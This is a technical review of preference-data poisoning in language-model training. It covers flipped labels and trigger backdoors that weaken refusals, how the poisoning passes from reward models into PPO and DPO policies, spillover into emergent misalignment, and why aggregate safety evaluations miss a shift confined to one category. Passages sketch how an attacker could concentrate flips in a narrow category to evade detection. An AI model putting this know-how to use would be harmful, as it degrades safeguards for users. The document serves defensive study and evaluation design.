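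The comparison with the secret word makes these figures harder to interpret. At 1% poisoning, the copy trained on the secret word still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests with angry phrases, although the attacker had added no angry phrases to its training data. The flipped labels may have made it more willing to answer violent requests of any kind, or Llama-3.1-8B might answer many such requests even when trained this way on clean labels. The main results include no unpoisoned model, so they don't show the size of the permissive shift. The difference between the two poisoned copies, 24 points at 1% and 34 points at 10%, is a reasonable estimate of how much the angry phrases themselves contributed.

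The unintended harm rate doesn't show whether the flips made the model more permissive about violence when the user wasn't angry, because there are no separate figures for the three groups of prompts and no clean model for comparison. Dutta and colleagues take the rate as a sign that the attack preserves normal behaviour, since it is about the same for both kinds of poisoning. But 28.1% of 200 prompts is about 56 harmful answers, and only 50 of the prompts were violent, so at least six of the harmful answers must have been responses to ordinary requests for help.

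Slight evidence suggests that they did. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the unintended harm rate by 4.4 points, or about nine answers. If all nine were responses to the 50 plain violent requests, the compliance rate on those requests rose by 18 points. The unintended harm rate also rose by 3 to 5 points in the Llama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but it hardly changed in the one with 1 billion and fell slightly in OPT-1.3B.

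Two variations suggest that the main effect doesn't depend on anger or on DPO. With fearful phrases instead of angry ones, the generalised success rate in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 71% at 1% poisoning and 80% at 10%. When the same model was tuned on the angry data using PPO and a poisoned reward model instead of DPO, the rate fell from 69% to 66% at 1% poisoning and from 81% to 75% at 10%. This fits the expectation that a separate reward model makes poisoning harder, but the protection was small.

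### How well filters and an AI auditor caught the poisoned data

Dutta and colleagues also tried six published defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at 10% poisoning. Three remove suspicious examples before training, and the others modify the trained model or check its answers as it writes them. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 76% of violent requests with new angry phrases. Five defences left this rate at 70% or higher.

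The exception was averaging the poisoned model's weights with those of a model trained on clean data. An equal mix lowered the rate to 53%, but when the poisoned model made up 80% of the mix, the rate was 72% and most of the benefit was lost. The method also has limited practical use, because a developer who has a comparable clean model has little need for the poisoned one.

They then asked GPT-5.2 to inspect 500 training examples, 50 of them poisoned, and to label each as clean or poisoned. They told one version of the auditor only about backdoor attacks in general. Another was also told that the attack involved anger, and a third was told what signs the alteration tended to leave in the text. The more information the auditor had, the more poisoned examples it caught and the fewer false alarms it raised. A defender would rarely have this information in advance, and Dutta and colleagues doubt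 that an approach that needs so much prior knowledge and manual work would be practical at scale.

These tests provide little evidence about plain label flips, which leave the text of the pair unchanged. The best-informed auditor relied on clues in the altered prompts, and a flip provides none. The auditor was also told that harmful content alone wasn't evidence of poisoning, which was sensible because the dataset was full of harmful prompts. But to check for flipped labels, an auditor has to decide whether the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one.

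### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Two poisoning rates aren't enough to show the shape of the relationship. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, provided an early and widely quoted answer by varying the rate from 0.01% to 5%. In this part of their work the attacker wanted a model to mention a name, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with a certain phrase. The logarithm of the frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate. For Tesla and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fitted line was

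log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction.

The formula from Fu and colleagues gives the name a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 19% at 4% and 79% at 5%. The first percentage point of poisoning quadruples the frequency, but the name remains rare, and nearly all of the increase comes at the highest rates. This counts against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. The formula also can't hold at every poisoning rate. For the name Trump in the same model, where the line fitted less well, it predicts a frequency above 100% once the rate passes about 2.7%.

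Other results show a different relationship between the amount of poisoned data and its effect. In the calculation for reward margins, the first flips have the largest effect when annotators largely agree. In the experiment with angry phrases, a poisoning rate of 1% already produced a success rate of 72%, and raising it to 10% added only 14 percentage points. These cases differ in the planted behaviour, the presence of a trigger and the number of contradicting labels, so no single curve can predict how much a given number of flips will change refusals in one category.

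Another part of *PoisonBench* is more relevant to refusals, although it also depends on a trigger. Fu and colleagues flipped labels so that the harmful answer was the chosen one when the trigger phrase was present, and left the supervised stage unchanged. They used a separate reward model to rate the harmlessness of the tuned policy's answers. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the rating fell by 22.7 points on prompts with the trigger and changed by less than 1 point on prompts without it. Replacing DPO with a variant designed for noisy preference labels reduced the fall to 19.4 points, and IPO, the most resistant method, reduced it to 15.9. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO does better partly because it overfits less.

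Larger size did not protect models from poisoning. Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the UltraFeedback data to degrade one quality at a time. Averaged over four qualities, the damage was smallest in a 1-billion-parameter model and greatest in the 32-billion-parameter model. The damage also varied greatly by quality. In the largest model, helpfulness ratings fell by 56 points and honesty ratings by only 11. A result for one quality is therefore a poor guide to how easily flipped labels could weaken another, such as caution about self-harm.

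### Subjects as triggers and tests without triggers

An experiment comes closer to a category attack when the topic of a prompt triggers the planted behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested one such case in October 2026.

The BenchDoor experiment tried to make models express negative opinions about artificial intelligence that the user had not asked for. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run. After this training, both tested models expressed such opinions more often on new prompts. However, the success rates suggested to the researchers that the preference learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote.

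Poisoned supervised training appears to do this more easily. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in which the subject of the prompt again served as the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data slanted the sentiment of 69% to 72% of answers on the target topic. The rate never exceeded 1.5% in a contrast scenario meant to detect spillover. These figures show how closely a model can tie a behaviour to a subject, but the attack used examples of the desired text rather than preference labels.

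Preference feedback can also have a strong effect when nothing contradicts it. In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues wrote the poisoned examples themselves and made them 10% of a set of 2,000. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers, while its score on a short test of general knowledge went from 63.2% to 62.9%. The falsehoods were about invented things the model had no earlier knowledge of, such as an animal called a "wag", and no honest labels contradicted the poisoned ones. An attacker who wants to weaken refusals, by contrast, has to overcome both the model's earlier safety training and the honest pairs that remain in the category.

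Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used no trigger. To teach Llama-3.1-8B a trait, such as overconfidence, formality or a fondness for goblins, they altered the data for 5% of the prompts in Dolci, a widely used open dataset, in both the supervised and the preference stage. Each trait became more common, and the model trained on goblins mentioned them in half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. The altered data contained new answers rather than flipped labels, and the traits applied to every subject, so the experiment doesn't show what flipping labels in a single category would do.

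Bhalla and colleagues altered both stages because, they argue, preference tuning can hardly teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows beforehand, at least not without damaging its other abilities. This may help explain why the learned preference carried over only partly in the BenchDoor experiment. It also suggests that flipped labels would have more effect in categories where a model already complies some of the time than in those where it almost always refuses.

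Bhalla and colleagues found a more direct example in the published Dolci preference data, which had not been poisoned. Some of its pairs favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model's overall safety score fell after DPO on this data. In one example, the model refused an unsafe request before DPO but largely complied afterwards, adding disclaimers. However, many of the narrow groups of prompts they identified each made up only about 0.1% of the data, and they note that groups this rare may not noticeably change the model's behaviour.

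## From a shifted reward model to a more permissive policy

Users never see a reward model's scores, so under PPO, flipped labels affect them only if a smaller or reversed reward margin changes the policy's answers. The PPO objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. It has an exact solution, so one can calculate how far a given margin would move the compliance rate if training reached the optimum, and compare this with experimental results.

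### The policy that perfect tuning would produce

For each prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the result as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward".

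To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose that every answer to a harmful request either complies or refuses, and that all answers of one kind have the same score. Dividing the probability of complying by the probability of refusing removes Z(x), which leaves

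odds of complying = reference odds · exp( −m / β )

where m is the reward margin. The table applies this to a reference model with a compliance rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The margins are those calculated earlier for a category in which 75% of honest labels favour the safe answer.

| Category flip rate | Reward margin | Compliance rate at β = 0.5 | Compliance rate at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
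| 0% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 25% | ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 75% | −ln(5/3) ≈ −0.51 | 13% | 40% |
| 100% | −ln 3 ≈ −1.10 | 32% | 93% |

At a flip rate of 25%, the compliance rate triples when β is 0.5 and rises 19-fold when β is 0.2, but the policy still refuses at least 98% of the requests. A small β amplifies the reward model's preference, whether it favors refusal or compliance. While the margin still favors refusal, as it does at this flip rate, the policy tuned at β = 0.2 complies less often than a policy tuned on clean labels at β = 0.5. Once the margin is negative, the policy tuned at the smaller β complies much more often.

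The effect also depends on how often the reference model complies. If it complied with 30% of requests, the same 25% flip rate at β = 0.5 would raise the tuned policy's compliance rate from 4.5% to 13%, an increase of almost 9 points, compared with 1.3 points in the table.

### What the calculation leaves out

PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes during training. A policy that complies with 5% of harmful requests produces about 50 harmful answers to 1,000 such requests, which is plenty for a poisoned reward model to reward. At a compliance rate of 0.01%, it would most likely produce none. With fully reversed labels and β = 0.2, the formula still predicts a rise from 0.01% to 2.4%, but PPO might never sample a harmful answer to reinforce.

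Training also stops long before the optimum, often after a single pass through the prompts. If none of the PPO prompts are about self-harm, any change in the policy's behavior on that subject has to carry over from training on other prompts.

These three limits tend to make the shift smaller than the formula predicts. The reward model's mistakes could change it in either direction. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers, but the policy writes new ones, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that strong optimisation can move a policy to where the scores are poorly constrained. A few overrated answers can then dominate. At β = 0.2, scoring 3 points above another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by about 3.3 million. If the higher-scoring answer is a vague refusal, the policy will write vague refusals, regardless of the average margin in the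 category.

### A reversed reward model and an unchanged policy

Rando and Tramèr ran the first experiment on how preference poisoning passes from the reward model to the policy, testing their secret-word attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model. The smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on prompts without the word was 74.5%, slightly higher than before poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 10%, its accuracy with the word was 27.2%, close to the 26.7% it would have scored by reversing every choice it made before poisoning.

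The policy was much harder to change than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr tuned policies of both sizes with PPO, then used a clean reward model to score the policies' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the secret word. The attack succeeded only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data. At lower rates, the reward model favoured harmful answers but the policy still refused.

Their explanation has two parts. More poisoned pairs made the reward model more confident in its reversed preferences, which corresponds to a more negative margin in the formula. The extra pairs also put more prompts with the secret word into the PPO stage, because the experiment used the same prompts in both stages, and this gave the policy more chances to produce harmful answers and receive high rewards for them. A second pass of PPO made the attack succeed at a poisoning rate of 3%, though less strongly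 than a single pass at 5%. Exploration and training time therefore seem to account for at least some of the resistance to poisoning. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF is robust to poisoned labels because it already has to work with labels from annotators who often disagree.

The average harmlessness score held steady on prompts without the secret word, but this measure can't distinguish a good refusal from a useless one. In the sample conversations that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies trained at 10% poisoning appear to give only an ellipsis in reply to several harmful prompts that lack the word.

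One version of the attack poisoned only conversations about murder. It succeeded at a poisoning rate of 3%, or roughly 1,300 conversations, a rate at which random poisoning had failed after one pass. The policy gave harmful answers to many prompts about murder but showed "limited generalization to other harmful topics". The attacker therefore needed fewer altered labels when they were all on one subject.

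Even in this version, every poisoned prompt contained the secret word, so the result doesn't show that flipped labels alone would make a policy more permissive about murder.

In the narrow attack, the reward model's accuracy on test prompts about all subjects with the secret word added was 30.2% at a poisoning rate of 3%, compared with 38.2% after random poisoning at the same rate. The reward model had apparently learned that the word reverses the preference on any subject, but the policy learned this mainly for murder, possibly because PPO had too few prompts on other subjects that contained the word. A narrow shift in the policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's other preferences are sound, and tuning a second policy on different prompts could reveal more of the damage.

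### Training the policy on the flipped pairs

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Substituting the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x) and gives the DPO loss, so with unlimited data and perfect training DPO would reach the compliance rates in the table. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that this equivalence depends on an implicit assumption, and that DPO optimises a different objective when the assumption fails.

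DPO also learns from comparisons of recorded answers, while PPO uses scores for answers that the policy has just written. In a comparison on Anthropic's preference data, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO kept improving at predicting which answer people preferred in unseen pairs, while the quality of its own answers peaked and then declined. With a learned reward model and reinforcement learning, the reward and the quality of the answers rose together over the range tested. An attacker who relies on DPO faces the same gap between ranking answers and writing them.

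In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of how well DPO and PPO resist poisoning. They trained three models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness data. When they added a trigger and picked the pairs at random, they had to poison about 4% to 5% of the data for DPO, much like PPO. When they picked pairs for their influence on training, poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect. Selecting pairs in a comparable way had not helped against PPO, perhaps because PPO trains the policy through a separate reward model rather than directly on the pairs.

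The figure of 0.5% depends on long training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 2's average rating rose from 2.1 after two passes through the data to 3.4 after five with influential pairs, but only from 2.0 to 2.3 with the same number of random pairs. Lowering β also strengthened the attack, as expected from the formula for a reversed preference. PPO's advantage may not be general, since it was only slightly harder to poison than DPO in the experiment with angry phrases.

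The tests without a trigger are more relevant to category attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that, in Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This fits the margin calculation for a category with 75% agreement. Flipping 50% of the labels at random brings the margin to zero, and so does flipping a selected 25% if all of those labels favoured the safe answer.

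Pathmanathan and colleagues call a poisoning rate of 25% impractical. That is probably true for an attack on all kinds of harmful requests, because it means altering more than 10,000 labels. But if an attack's success depends on the flip rate within the targeted category, an attacker could reach 25% in a category that makes up 2% of the data by altering only 0.5% of the dataset. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the attack would probably fail in a model with no feature that distinguishes the category.

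In its experiment on negative opinions about AI, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured the gap between preferring the poisoned answers and writing them. The table shows how often each model gave the poisoned answer in a training pair a higher probability than the other answer, and how often it expressed the planted opinion in response to new prompts about AI.

| Model | Preferred the poisoned answer, before → after | Wrote a negative opinion, before → after |
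|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

In the same paper's main experiments, which used supervised training, the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of tests. The paper suggests that DPO had less effect because it only compares the two answers with each other. For example, training could take the chosen answer from a hundred times less likely than the rejected one to a hundred times more likely. The loss on that pair would then be very small, even if both answers were still so unlikely that the policy never wrote either.

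This result is only a rough guide to how refusals would change, because both models almost never complained about AI before the attack, whereas many models already comply with some of the harmful requests in a category. Each model was also trained with DPO only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

### Poison in two training stages

A harmful answer becomes common when the reference model gives it a reasonable probability and the reward model scores it highly. An attacker who can alter only the probability or only the score may fail, but two weak attacks at different stages succeed together. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with a trigger phrase on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

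After 2% of the refusals in the supervised stage were poisoned, the models answered more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. Subsequent preference tuning on clean data, with either PPO or DPO, reduced this to almost zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data while leaving the supervised stage clean also had almost no effect after PPO. The attack largely succeeded when both the supervised data and the reward model's data were poisoned.

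The formula reproduces this pattern with β = 0.2 and margins of ln 3 in either direction. If poisoned supervised training raises the compliance rate to 90%, a clean reward model lowers it to 3.6%. If the supervised data are clean and the rate starts at 0.01%, a reversed reward model raises it to 2.4% at most. If the rate starts at 90% and the reward model is also reversed, the rate rises above 99.9%.

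Sanderson and colleagues are inconsistent about how model size affects this. In the text, they describe the 1.7-billion-parameter model as entirely resistant in the PPO experiments, but a chart in which the combined attack succeeds is captioned as showing results for that model.

For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in the supervised stage, so their models trained on the chosen answers, including harmful ones. They state that the attack also works with clean supervised data, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect from a poisoned reward model alone at the same 5% rate. The 5% threshold in Rando and Tramèr's experiment may therefore partly reflect poisoning in both stages.

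With DPO, poisoned preference data could succeed without any poisoning in the supervised stage. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs led the 1.7-billion-parameter model to give harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the supervised stage and 1% of the preference pairs raised this to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues present these as two ways to divide the same amount of poisoning, but the split attack altered less data because the supervised percentage refers only to the 4,500 refusals. It altered about 22 supervised examples and 425 preference pairs, compared with roughly 640 pairs for the attack on DPO alone.

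The order of the stages also mattered. A clean DPO stage between supervised training and PPO suppressed the behaviour planted in the supervised stage, and a poisoned reward model could no longer bring it back. Behaviour planted during DPO persisted into a PPO stage with a poisoned reward model. Clean preference data thus protected against poison from an earlier stage only if the later stages were also clean or the clean stage had removed nearly all of the effect.

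In another test, two attackers used different trigger phrases. When a prompt contained both phrases, the later attack dominated. In a category attack, the prompt's subject would act as a shared trigger, so two data suppliers who each weakened refusals about self-harm might reinforce each other without contact. One supplier might weaken refusals by accident, with supervised examples that are too lenient. This is an inference from experiments that all used triggers.

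### Rewards without preference labels

Sanderson and colleagues did not test group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. In the version they describe, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the answers that score higher than others in the group. This process uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip, so the researchers consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning when one trusted organisation runs the training. They also cite a successful attack on a decentralised version, in which untrusted computers generated some of the answers.

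The protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO. *Ultra-DPO* used GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences, and flipped labels could affect a policy through such a reward model just as they do under PPO.

Rules work well where a program can check the result, such as by comparing the answer to a math problem with the known solution. Refusals are much harder to check. A program could look for standard refusal phrases, but rewarding those phrases would encourage over-refusal, and a dangerous answer can also begin with an apology. It usually takes judgement to tell whether a reply to someone who mentions self-harm is supportive or dangerous, so a developer needs human raters or a trained grader, and an attacker can try to corrupt either.

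A grader that applies written rules could still make the attack harder, since a few hundred altered votes would no longer directly change the reward. But the developer would also need to protect the grader's own training and any separate stage that still uses preference labels to teach refusals. Using rule-checked rewards to train a model's mathematics does not protect its refusals.

### Whether a narrow shift stays narrow

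Fine-tuning on bad examples from one field sometimes causes bad behaviour in many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. If flipped labels in one category had a similar effect, the damage would spread well beyond the attacker's target.

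How far bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause this spread and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside that subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Qwen's low score may reflect its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network unchanged. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the content of the bad answers caused the change.

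In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), harmful behaviour also spread most to the prompts closest to the fine-tuning data. Across 822 test prompts, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, with distance measured in the original model's internal representation of the text. This average uses the best layer of each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance from requests for advice to code, roughly halved the effect. The format of poisoned pairs, as well as their subject, could therefore influence where a shift spreads.

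Some of the reported effects may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Most of this work used supervised training on harmful text, and the one direct comparison suggests that preference pairs spread harmful behaviour less. Puri and Prakash trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same 1,000 reversed medical pairs that had corrupted their reward model. The share of test pairs in which the model gave the harmful answer a higher probability rose from 24.8% to 66.8%, compared with 87.6% for the reward model. None of the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to general questions was misaligned, whereas supervised training on the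 harmful answers produced misaligned replies in 1.2% to 8% of cases. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy with their corrupted reward models, so it is unknown whether PPO would have done more damage than DPO.

Emergent misalignment covers more than compliance with harmful requests. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a permissive shift spreads. They removed refusals in one category with a method that resembles half of a flipped preference pair, with the model's own refusal as the rejected answer and no chosen answer. The table gives refusal rates for Mistral 7B. "General safety" is a mixed category drawn from several public sets of harmful prompts. In the last column, training also included examples of refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless requests.

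| Test category | Original model | Refusals removed in cybersecurity | Refusals removed in general safety | General safety, with refusals from other categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |

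Removing refusals in cybersecurity had a sizeable effect on general safety and little effect elsewhere. Removing them in general safety weakened refusals in most other categories. The same contrast appeared in a Qwen model. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the models' internal representation of general safety overlapped with that of every other category, while that of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with general safety. This fits the finding that nearby prompts change most. An attacker who targets a well-defined subject therefore has a better chance of containing the shift than one who targets a broad class of harmful requests.

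Adding refusals from the other categories fully restored refusals in cybersecurity in Mistral, but only partly restored them in bias. In the Qwen model, refusals in cybersecurity recovered to 55%, compared with 93% originally. These runs are closer to a preference dataset with flipped labels in one category, because such a dataset also contains unflipped labels from the others. They suggest that some spillover can remain even when the training data support refusing in every category but one.

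Models can also learn a narrow change in refusals while improving elsewhere. In one case, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* made two small models less permissive by training them to refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use. The 266 poisoned examples made up 2% of the supervised training data. On new requests about these subjects, the models refused 92% and almost 100% of the time. They refused harmless requests about other sensitive subjects far less often than comparable models trained without this data, and the Qwen model's score rose from 53% to 90%. The attack used written refusals instead of preference labels, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse requests about a particular subject without any secret word.

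The penalty for moving away from the reference model might also help to keep the permissive shift from flipped labels within the targeted category. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn narrow misalignment if training includes a KL penalty, whereas ordinary training tends to produce broad misalignment because that fits the data more efficiently. Both PPO and DPO include a form of this penalty. A narrow shift would protect users who ask about other subjects, but it would also leave fewer signs of the attack elsewhere.

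## Why aggregate checks can miss the shift

An aggregate check reports one average over many categories, so it barely changes when a model becomes more permissive in only one of them. Suppose a developer tests reward models on 2,200 preference pairs, 44 of which (2%) concern self-harm. A clean model agrees with the human choice on 75% of the pairs in every category. A model trained on flipped self-harm labels agrees on only 25% of the self-harm pairs, or 11 instead of 33, and performs the same as the clean model elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is 74%, compared with 75% for the clean model.

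A score on 2,200 pairs also varies with which pairs happen to be in the test. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,200), or 0.92 points, so a one-point drop is unremarkable. On the 44 self-harm pairs alone, the standard error is 6.5 points and the drop is 50 points, almost eight standard errors. Scoring those pairs separately would therefore expose the attack, using data the developer already has.

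If a category makes up a share s of the test pairs, a drop in its score lowers the overall average by only s times as much. The average has a smaller standard error because it covers more pairs, but this only partly offsets the smaller drop. Measured in standard errors, the drop in the average is √s times the drop in the category, or about one-seventh as large for a share of 2% and half as large for a share of 25%.

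The shift shows up in an average when the category is a large part of the test. If a quarter of the 2,200 pairs concerned self-harm, overall accuracy would fall to 62.5%, a drop of more than 13 standard errors. A share of about 5% would usually be enough to reveal a complete reversal if the developer knew the clean model's accuracy precisely. Entezami and Naseh's flips lowered overall accuracy noticeably, but hate speech made up a quarter of their training pairs. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, accuracy on prompts without the secret word did not fall.

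A larger test makes a small drop easier to detect but doesn't identify its cause. With 22,000 pairs, a one-point drop is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real. But a developer who has also changed the training data and settings since the last release could easily attribute such a small drop to those changes.

### How many prompts one category needs

For a tuned policy, the quantity to compare is the compliance rate. Suppose a clean model answers 2% of the harmful requests in a category and an altered model answers 10%. The number of prompts that each model must answer for a test to detect this difference is roughly

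n = [ z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates and p̄ is their average. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real change. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, which gives about 140 prompts.

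A developer who doesn't know which category to suspect has to test them all. With twenty independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here. This raises z₁ to 3.02 and the required sample to about 260 prompts per category, or 5,200 prompts for each model.

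| Rise in compliance rate | Prompts per model, one category tested | Prompts per category and model, twenty tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 590 | 1,120 |
| 2% to 10% | 140 | 260 |
| 2% to 20% | 50 | 90 |

These sample sizes are minimums. An exact test, which is better suited to small counts, needs about 160 prompts instead of 140. The formula also treats every prompt as independent, but ten rewordings of the same request provide much less information than ten different requests. With only 44 prompts, the clean model would give about one harmful answer and the altered model about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

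### What system cards report by category

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, combines results from 16 policy areas and seven languages into one score. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5.

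Most of that 1.67-point gap came from requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas have equal weight, the harmless rate for that area must have fallen by at least 13 points to account for more than half of the gap. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly. Nothing suggests that anybody tampered with labels, but a large change in one area still produced only a small change in the average.

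The card has separate single-turn scores for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections, but none for illegal substances. The election test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, enough to detect a rise in compliance from 2% to 10% even after correcting for testing twenty categories.

Tests of longer conversations are much smaller. On self-harm, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations. The second figure has a margin of error of ±14 points, which implies about 50 conversations. With so few, a comparison of two models would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate only if the drop were nearly 30 points.

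A category score can hide a shift in a smaller group, just as an overall score can hide a shift in one category. The single-turn self-harm score pools all seven languages. If one contractor had labelled all the Hindi pairs and poisoned them, a shift limited to Hindi would change the pooled score by only about a seventh as much as the Hindi score.

Safeguards around the model can also mask a change in the model itself. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the ranking reverses, with Fable 5.1 responding harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and Opus 5 to 98.54%. A company that tested only its finished product could miss a shift that still affects customers who build on the model without that system prompt.

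OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists the share of safe answers in nine categories. The table below shows four of them and the simple average of all nine.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Average of all nine | 93.6% | 91.8% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 performed on par and that most of the declines were not statistically significant. The card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so readers can't check whether the decline on extremism was significant. With 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 would have failed on three and GPT-5.4 on none, which could well be chance. With 80 prompts, it would be six against none, which would be hard to dismiss. OpenAI traced the decline on hate to requests to translate disallowed content, which its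 rules permit, so that decline was a false alarm. Even with a breakdown by category, somebody still has to read the answers behind a suspicious score.

OpenAI built this test from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well. In the GPT-5 system card, it had announced plans to stop publishing an older test on which its recent models scored almost perfectly. A test with near-perfect scores can still catch a large decline in safety but may miss the start of one. In the earlier calculation, the same flips raised compliance by more points on requests that the reference model already answered fairly often, so difficult prompts are likely to reveal a permissive shift sooner.

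A test can also have no prompts on the targeted subject. For example, the nine categories for GPT-5.5 don't include disordered eating, although Anthropic tests it separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes eating disorders among six categories tested for users under 18.

### Averages over ordinary traffic

Aggregate checks can miss a shift in one category even when the prompts are realistic. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast about the same number of violations on average as for GPT-5.5. But the rate for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, which was partly offset by a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%.

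OpenAI found only these two changes statistically significant. It used a 10% significance level with no correction for multiple comparisons, so ten independent categories would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. A looser threshold makes sense for a screening test if someone investigates the alarms.

Unlike the compliance rate, these rates also count violations among all conversation turns, most of which contain nothing to refuse. If one turn in a thousand contains a harmful request in the targeted category, a rise in compliance from 2% to 10% raises the violation rate from 2 to 10 per 100,000 turns. Detecting that rise at 5% significance and 80% power would take almost 150,000 sampled turns per model, compared with about 140 prompts in a test of that category alone. The traffic sample is better for estimating how many users a shift would affect.

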